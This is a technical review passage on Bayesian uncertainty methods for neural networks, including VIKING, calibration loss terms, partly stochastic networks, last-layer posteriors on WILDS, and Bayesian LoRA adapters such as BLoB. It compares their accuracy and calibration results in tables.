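Together, the five low-rank networks store about 7.4 million numbers, fewer than one deterministic network. That makes the result promising for devices with little storage, but it comes from a single run tested on 872 sentences.

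### VIKING's two variances

VIKING divides the space of all weights in two, according to whether a direction affects the fit to the training data. Many changes to a network's weights have no such effect. For example, in the network w₁ · ReLU(w₂x), doubling w₂ and halving w₁ gives exactly the same function. Fadel and colleagues use one variance for all directions that leave the loss on every training example unchanged, to a first approximation, and another for all perpendicular directions:

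Σ = σ_ker² P + σ_im² (I − P)

The matrix P projects a weight vector onto the directions that do not affect the loss. The method stores only one mean per weight and these two variances, but it allows correlations between any weights in the network.

VIKING can exactly reproduce the posterior from the earlier regression with two equal inputs. That posterior has variance 0.0099 in the weight direction that affects the fit and 1 in the direction that doesn't, so setting σ_im² = 0.0099 and σ_ker² = 1 matches it, including the correlation of −0.98 between the two weights. But VIKING gives every direction that affects the fit the same variance, even if the data determine some of them much more precisely than others.

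Sampling requires projecting random noise ε onto the directions that do not affect the loss:

ε_ker = ε − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jε

J contains the gradient of each training example's loss. For 50,000 examples, JJᵀ has 2.5 billion entries, so VIKING projects with one minibatch at a time. The projection also changes as the weights move, so each update mixes the previous projected sample with fresh noise before projecting again. Without fresh noise, the network fitted the training data quickly but did worse on test data. Each update runs ten iterations of a numerical solver for the projections, and each iteration needs its own backward pass. Fadel and colleagues count 50 training passes with VIKING as roughly equal in computation to 300 with SGLD.

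The table gives their results for small residual networks.

| Method | Accuracy, SVHN | Confidence, SVHN | NLL, SVHN | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Confidence, CIFAR-10 | NLL, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.947 | 0.963 | 0.201 | 0.824 | 0.869 | 0.536 |
| IVON | 0.943 | 0.888 | 0.302 | 0.835 | 0.763 | 0.817 |
| VIKING | 0.960 | 0.964 | 0.177 | 0.877 | 0.893 | 0.407 |
| Deep ensemble (5) | 0.965 | 0.955 | 0.231 | 0.919 | 0.891 | 0.486 |

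Of these methods, VIKING had the average confidence closest to its accuracy on both datasets, and it had the lowest NLL, though the ensemble was more accurate. Fadel and colleagues also report ECE, but some of their values are impossible under the usual definition. Their deterministic network for MNIST had an accuracy of 0.986 and an average confidence of 0.996, so its ECE could not exceed 0.018, yet they report 0.247.

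VIKING also detected unfamiliar images better than IVON in most tests. With networks trained on digits, VIKING detected pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.948 for IVON and 0.928 for the deterministic network.

Part of VIKING's advantage comes from regularisation. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was five percentage points above the deterministic network's, and Fadel and colleagues suggest that sampling around the current weights helps the network generalise. In a smaller test on pictures of clothing, they kept a trained network's weights fixed and tuned only the two variances. This worked well, but training the weights too worked better. They multiply the KL term by a factor below one (0.0001 in these smaller tests), so VIKING does not approximate the ordinary posterior.

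### Adding a calibration term to the loss

The calibration term that Xu and colleagues added to the loss for medical images uses both confidence and entropy, because predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. With three classes and a confidence of 0.9, the entropy is 0.325 if one other class has all the remaining probability and 0.394 if the other two share it equally. The table shows the quantity that the loss is meant to reduce for each training example.

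| Prediction | Confidence above 0.9 | Confidence of 0.9 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Entropy minus the lowest possible at that confidence | 0.9 minus confidence |
| Wrong | Confidence minus 0.9 | Highest possible entropy at that confidence minus entropy |

Xu and colleagues rescale each quantity to a number d between 0 and 1 and minimise

loss = −ELBO + β Σ −log(1 − d)

The penalty grows without limit as d approaches 1. They set β to zero for the first 5 to 30 passes through the data, so the network learns to classify before the new term takes effect. With two classes, the lowest and highest possible entropies are equal, so only confidence matters.

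They trained mean-field networks on 39,580 chest X-rays in three classes, 2,929 retinal photographs in five classes and 5,973 images of skin lesions in seven classes. Their main score, AvU, is the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain.

| Training data | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, added term | AvU, plain | AvU, added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 95% | 97% | 0.43 | 0.90 |
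| Retinal photographs | 80% | 81% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| A quarter of the retinal photographs | 70% | 76% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Skin lesions | 81% | 85% | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The accuracy gain on the reduced retinal dataset suggests that the added term also acts as a regulariser. But the term does more than regularise. When Xu and colleagues balanced the retinal classes, adding it raised AvU from 0.61 to 0.79 and left accuracy unchanged at 82%.

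AvU measures almost the same thing that the new term rewards, so AvU was likely to improve. Xu and colleagues report ECE only for networks trained with the term, so their results don't show how much it improved calibration as usually measured. The X-ray experiment also used a single random seed.

Their second adjustment applies separate temperatures to certain and uncertain predictions after training. It raised the ECE on X-rays from 0.006 to 0.010, while ordinary temperature scaling lowered it to 0.004. However, it helped the network detect X-rays showing five other lung conditions, raising AUROC from 0.711 to 0.745. The best detector based on the network's internal features reached 0.650.

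The plain X-ray network may also have been an easy baseline to beat. Its accuracy was 95% and its AvU was 0.43, so at least 52% of its predictions must have been correct but uncertain, which means it was underconfident. A single temperature below one would have made those predictions more certain without retraining, but Xu and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to the network trained with the new loss.

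## Last-layer posteriors and fine-tuned models

Giving every weight a distribution takes a lot of computation, and on CIFAR-10 it may also have reduced accuracy. Researchers have therefore tried learning distributions for only some of the weights and fixed values for the rest. This also makes Bayes by Backprop practical for large pretrained models, where learning even two numbers for every weight would be difficult.

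### How few random weights are enough

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that saving computation is not the only reason to use a partly random network instead of a fully Bayesian one. They prove that a wide enough network with fixed weights and only n random biases can match any continuous distribution of an n-dimensional output, for every input in a bounded region.

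The proof uses the fact that a random output can always be written as a fixed function of the input and independent Gaussian noise. For example, suppose the correct output for an input x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and x. Drawing z from N(0, 1) and computing y = x · Φ(z) gives this distribution, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below z. A wide network that receives x and z can approximate this function closely, and one random bias in an early layer can supply z.

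In regression, the noise must enter before the last layer. If only the last layer's weights are random and Gaussian, the output is also Gaussian, so it cannot match the flat distribution in the example. Classification avoids this limit because a network can output the class probabilities directly. The proof also needs some units without noise to carry the input intact to later layers. If every weight in a layer is random, the noise can destroy information about the input. The theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, and training may not find it.

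A strict Bayesian would still want a distribution over every unknown weight. Sharma and colleagues reply that this argument requires an accurate posterior, which even HMC has not provided. They counted how often the three HMC chains from Izmailov and colleagues all chose the same class. The chains agreed on 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images but on fewer than 60% for some corruptions. Sets of samples redrawn from a single chain agreed on more than 94%, so a shortage of samples does not explain the disagreement between chains.

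Sharma and colleagues then compared networks in which every weight is random with networks in which only some are, using HMC, Laplace approximations, SWAG and mean-field inference. They found no consistent benefit from making every weight random. The table gives their mean-field results for a 28-layer residual network on clean images, with five weight samples per prediction.

| Layers with distributions | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | NLL, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | NLL, CIFAR-100 |
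|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (deterministic) | 95.6% | 0.187 | 79.3% | 0.862 |
| All | 94.7% | 0.214 | 77.7% | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 95.7% | 0.187 | 79.5% | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 95.6% | 0.189 | 78.9% | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 95.6% | 0.168 | 79.0% | 0.834 |

The fully random network was the worst on every measure, even though it used tuned settings and the partly random ones did not. The network with a random input layer performed almost the same as the deterministic one, so it beat the fully random network only because full randomness made results worse. Only the network with a random output layer and last block had a clearly better NLL than the deterministic one.

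The experiments on corrupted images used other methods. With a Laplace approximation, making only the input and output layers random worked slightly better than making all layers random, and used 900 times fewer random weights. With SWAG, making only the input layer and the first block random worked best.

Making only some of the weights random also reduced one of the main errors of mean-field inference, which is too little uncertainty between clusters of training points. On a one-input regression problem, a network with a random output layer was much more uncertain there than a fully random one. With HMC, as more of the weights were sampled, predictions on regression data with gaps first improved and then got worse.

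### Last-layer results under shift

The 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues found less encouraging results for last-layer distributions. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the last-layer version of Bayes by Backprop had a median ECE of 0.135, compared with 0.127 for the deterministic network and 0.064 for the version with a random layer in each residual branch. On corrupted ImageNet images, its median NLL was 3.504, compared with 2.912 for the deterministic network.

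Results on other data were mixed. On Criteo's online advertising data, the last-layer version had a higher median ECE than the deterministic network (0.127 against 0.097) but a lower NLL (0.633 against 0.788). Ovadia and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to sort messages from ten newsgroups. On text from other sources, the last-layer version made more confident mistakes than the deterministic network.

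Sharma and colleagues also found that their output-layer network did no better than the deterministic one. A likely reason is that all the sampled last layers receive the same features. If blurring an image of a cat gives it the features of a dog, nearly every sampled layer will label it a dog. A corruption can even reduce the uncertainty. If a last-layer weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 and blur reduces its feature from 2 to 1, the standard deviation of that feature's contribution to the logit falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

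### Fine-tuned image networks

A distribution over a new last layer might work better in a pretrained network, which already has useful features. Seligmann and colleagues tested this on WILDS, a collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data because of real changes, such as new cameras or writers. They used Bayes by Backprop on six of the datasets and fine-tuned pretrained networks on five of those six.

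The exception was PovertyMap, where every layer was trained from scratch. In whichever areas were harder to predict, urban or rural, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.500 for Bayes by Backprop and 0.487 for the deterministic network, a difference well within the error. The average coverage gap of the prediction intervals was 0.333 for Bayes by Backprop, 0.382 for the deterministic network and 0.316 for dropout.

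The other three image tasks were:

- iWildCam, which asks for the animal species in photographs from new camera locations;
- FMoW, which asks for the type of building or land use in satellite images from later years;
- RxRx1, which asks which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received, using images from new experimental batches.

The table gives results on the shifted test data. The FMoW figures are for the region of the world where each method was least accurate.

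| Method | Accuracy, iWildCam | ECE, iWildCam | Accuracy, FMoW | ECE, FMoW | Accuracy, RxRx1 | ECE, RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.708 | 0.140 | 0.310 | 0.526 | 0.083 | 0.262 |
| Bayes by Backprop, last layer | 0.718 | 0.097 | 0.306 | 0.448 | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.710 | 0.138 | 0.307 | 0.520 | 0.083 | 0.288 |
| SWAG | 0.733 | 0.117 | 0.308 | 0.501 | 0.086 | 0.301 |
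| Laplace, last layer | 0.694 | 0.053 | 0.212 | 0.590 | 0.010 | 0.099 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.752 | 0.019 | 0.342 | 0.271 | 0.122 | 0.071 |

On iWildCam and FMoW, last-layer Bayes by Backprop was about as accurate as the deterministic network and had a lower ECE than dropout or SWAG. However, its NLL on FMoW was worse, at 6.674 against 5.439 for the deterministic network. Given their similar accuracy, this means Bayes by Backprop was less overconfident on average but gave some true classes far lower probabilities than the deterministic network did. The ensemble was more accurate than Bayes by Backprop on all three tasks and better calibrated on iWildCam and FMoW.

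On RxRx1, Bayes by Backprop was less than half as accurate as the deterministic network. Its ECE was low only because its average confidence was about 8%. Its NLL of 6.837 was barely better than the 7.038 from giving all 1,139 treatments equal probability, although the deterministic network's NLL was even worse, at 7.197. Bayes by Backprop was also less than half as accurate on images from the training batches (0.046 against 0.105), so shift did not cause the loss of accuracy.

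Seligmann and colleagues tried narrower priors, which lowered accuracy further. Multiplying the KL term by 0.2 raised accuracy only to 0.046. The size of the last layer may be part of the problem, since 2,048 features and 1,139 classes give it 2.3 million weights, six times as many as on iWildCam. But the small gain from reducing the KL term suggests that the penalty on those weights is not the whole explanation.

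Distributions over weights may not address the main cause of a model's lower accuracy on shifted data. On Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue images from different hospitals, Seligmann and colleagues removed the accuracy gap between familiar and shifted images by making batch normalisation use statistics from each test batch instead of averages from training.

### Fine-tuned text classifiers

The two text tasks used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. In CivilComments, the model predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and each method is scored on the demographic group for which it is least accurate. In Amazon, the model predicts the star rating of a product review, and the test reviews come from reviewers who are not in the training data.

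| Method | Accuracy, CivilComments | ECE, CivilComments | Accuracy, Amazon | ECE, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.420 | 0.353 | 0.655 | 0.067 |
| Bayes by Backprop, last layer | 0.537 | 0.362 | 0.695 | 0.154 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.326 | 0.417 | 0.657 | 0.020 |
| SWAG | 0.448 | 0.197 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.419 | 0.349 | 0.659 | 0.058 |
| Ensemble of Bayes by Backprop | 0.525 | 0.338 | 0.709 | 0.105 |

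Bayes by Backprop was much more accurate than the deterministic model on both tasks, although its 54% accuracy on the worst CivilComments group was little better than random guessing. Its calibration was no better on CivilComments and clearly worse on Amazon, where its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than the deterministic model's but its average confidence was 13 points higher.

Model averaging is unlikely to explain this, because it tends to lower confidence. Bayes by Backprop also gained 5 points of accuracy on reviews from familiar reviewers, so it may have fitted the task more closely. To test whether weaker regularisation was responsible, Seligmann and colleagues reduced the deterministic model's weight decay on CivilComments. This improved its accuracy, but Bayes by Backprop still did better. On Amazon, last-layer versions of dropout and SWAG did no better than the deterministic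 model, so restricting the randomness to the last layer does not explain the gain either.

Ensembles of deterministic models hardly helped on either text task. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members, which all start from the same pretrained weights, end up at the same peak of the posterior and make similar predictions. This can't be the full explanation, because the image ensembles also started from the same pretrained weights, except in their last layers, and still did very well. The number of training updates was similar too, at 84,000 on CivilComments, a text task, and 97,000 on iWildCam, an image task. The failure may therefore depend on the task or on DistilBERT, the only language model they tested. An ensemble of Bayes by Backprop models did help on Amazon, lowering the NLL from 0.898 to 0.748, the best result in the comparison.

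### Random adapters for language models

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a large language model. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096, B can be 4,096 × 8 and A can be 8 × 4,096. B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can still make the model very overconfident.

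*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applies Bayes by Backprop to these corrections, also known as adapters. It learns an independent Gaussian for each entry of A and a single value for each entry of B. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. If B were random too, its noise would disturb the pretrained model from the start.

The entries of A are independent, but weights in the same column of W depend on the same entries of A, so they can vary together, as in the low-rank networks of Toure and Stephens. Weights in different columns remain independent.

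With a prior of N(0, σ_p²) for each entry of A, the KL divergence has an exact formula:

KL = Σ [ln(σ_p/σ) + (μ² + σ²)/(2σ_p²) − ½]

The sum covers only the entries of A, but Wang and colleagues prove that it equals the KL divergence for the full matrix W under a particular prior centred on the pretrained weights. That prior depends on B, so it changes during training.

They also parameterized the standard deviation as σ = G² instead of σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)). When σ is 0.0001, the KL term's gradient is about −200 for G but only −1 for ρ, so very small standard deviations can grow faster with the first form. Flipout reduces the gradient noise, and training needs only one weight sample per update.

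Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023, on six sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. The table shows two of them: a small version of Winogrande, which tests what a blank in a sentence stands for, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The ensemble had three adapters, and the Laplace method fitted a Gaussian around a trained adapter.

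| Method | Accuracy, Winogrande | ECE, Winogrande | Accuracy, ARC-Easy | ECE, ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 69.0% | 0.298 | 85.7% | 0.131 |
| Ensemble | 69.6% | 0.285 | 84.4% | 0.126 |
| Standard Bayes by Backprop on A | 56.5% | 0.218 | 85.9% | 0.123 |
| Laplace | 69.2% | 0.042 | 80.1% | 0.333 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 70.9% | 0.206 | 86.7% | 0.094 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 69.1% | 0.094 | 85.6% | 0.036 |

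BLoB had a much lower ECE than ordinary LoRA, with no loss of accuracy. On both datasets, somewhat less than half of the reduction came from better mean weights and the rest from averaging. The Laplace method was better calibrated than BLoB on Winogrande but failed on ARC-Easy. All methods used the same settings on nearly every dataset, so separate tuning might have prevented that failure. On BoolQ, a larger dataset of yes-or-no questions, ordinary LoRA already had an ECE of only 0.032, so there was less to correct.

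The advantage over other methods was smaller when the test data differed from the training data. Wang and colleagues trained adapters on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested them on harder school questions from ARC-Challenge and on college physics.

| Method | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, physics | ECE, physics | NLL, physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
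| Ordinary LoRA | 66.2% | 0.222 | 28.8% | 0.296 | 1.66 |
| Ensemble | 67.3% | 0.076 | 30.6% | 0.175 | 1.39 |
| Laplace | 69.1% | 0.058 | 31.6% | 0.139 | 1.36 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 67.7% | 0.096 | 31.6% | 0.183 | 1.46 |

BLoB was much better calibrated than ordinary LoRA, but the Laplace method and the ensemble had lower ECE on both tests. The ensemble result also shows that fine-tuned language models can benefit from ensembling under shift, although DistilBERT did not. Assigning a probability of 0.25 to each of the four options in the physics questions gives an NLL of 1.39. BLoB's NLL was slightly higher, which means it was still too confident about questions it could hardly answer.

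### Later adapters and newer models

Later methods differ mainly in where they put the randomness. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods from 2025. ScalaBL learns a distribution over only r numbers per layer, where r is the adapter's rank, and uses the adapter's matrices A and B to turn each draw into a change to the full weight matrix. Training-Free Bayesianization adds noise to a finished adapter, searching for the highest noise level that keeps performance on a chosen dataset within a set tolerance.

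*BaLoRA* (2026) keeps a random A but adds a small network that adjusts the amount of noise for each input. Users can merge the mean adapter into the pretrained weights, which removes the extra computation at prediction time but also removes model averaging. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) randomly switches off some of the r components instead of adding noise to individual weights. *BaRA* (2026) uses a Bayesian method to choose the rank separately for each input.

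*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) bases its adapter on sparse Gaussian processes, which summarise a distribution over functions with a small set of variables. In models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, the adapter reduced ECE by up to 84% and took about 1.2 times as much computation to train as ordinary LoRA.

Samplawski and colleagues question whether the usual tests can show a benefit from such methods. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models, released in 2025, with ordinary LoRA and measured how much the models improved.

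| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
| Winogrande, small | 0.511 | 0.760 | 1.656 | 2.614 |
| Circuit Logic | 0.387 | 0.842 | 2.007 | 0.294 |
| MathVerse | 0.502 | 0.513 | 1.749 | 4.757 |

On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning taught the model almost nothing new, so a Bayesian adapter mainly recalibrates answers the model could already give. Temperature scaling can do much of this recalibration with a single number. On OpenBookQA, where fine-tuning also brought little improvement, Samplawski and colleagues found temperature scaling competitive with BLoB and Training-Free Bayesianization across a range of model sizes. On Winogrande, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 25 percentage points but worsened the NLL. This is a sign of severe overconfidence, which gives a Bayesian method more to correct. But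 all the methods converged to similar performance as the researchers increased the amount of Winogrande training data.

The benchmark covers text models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and versions that also accept images, which have 2 to 8 billion. BLoB has thus been tested on models much newer than Llama 2, but on none of the strongest models of late 2026. Training an adapter requires access to a model's weights, so outside researchers cannot test BLoB on models whose developers keep the weights private. Wang and colleagues tested BLoB only on classification, where the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, and left its effect on generated text to further research.
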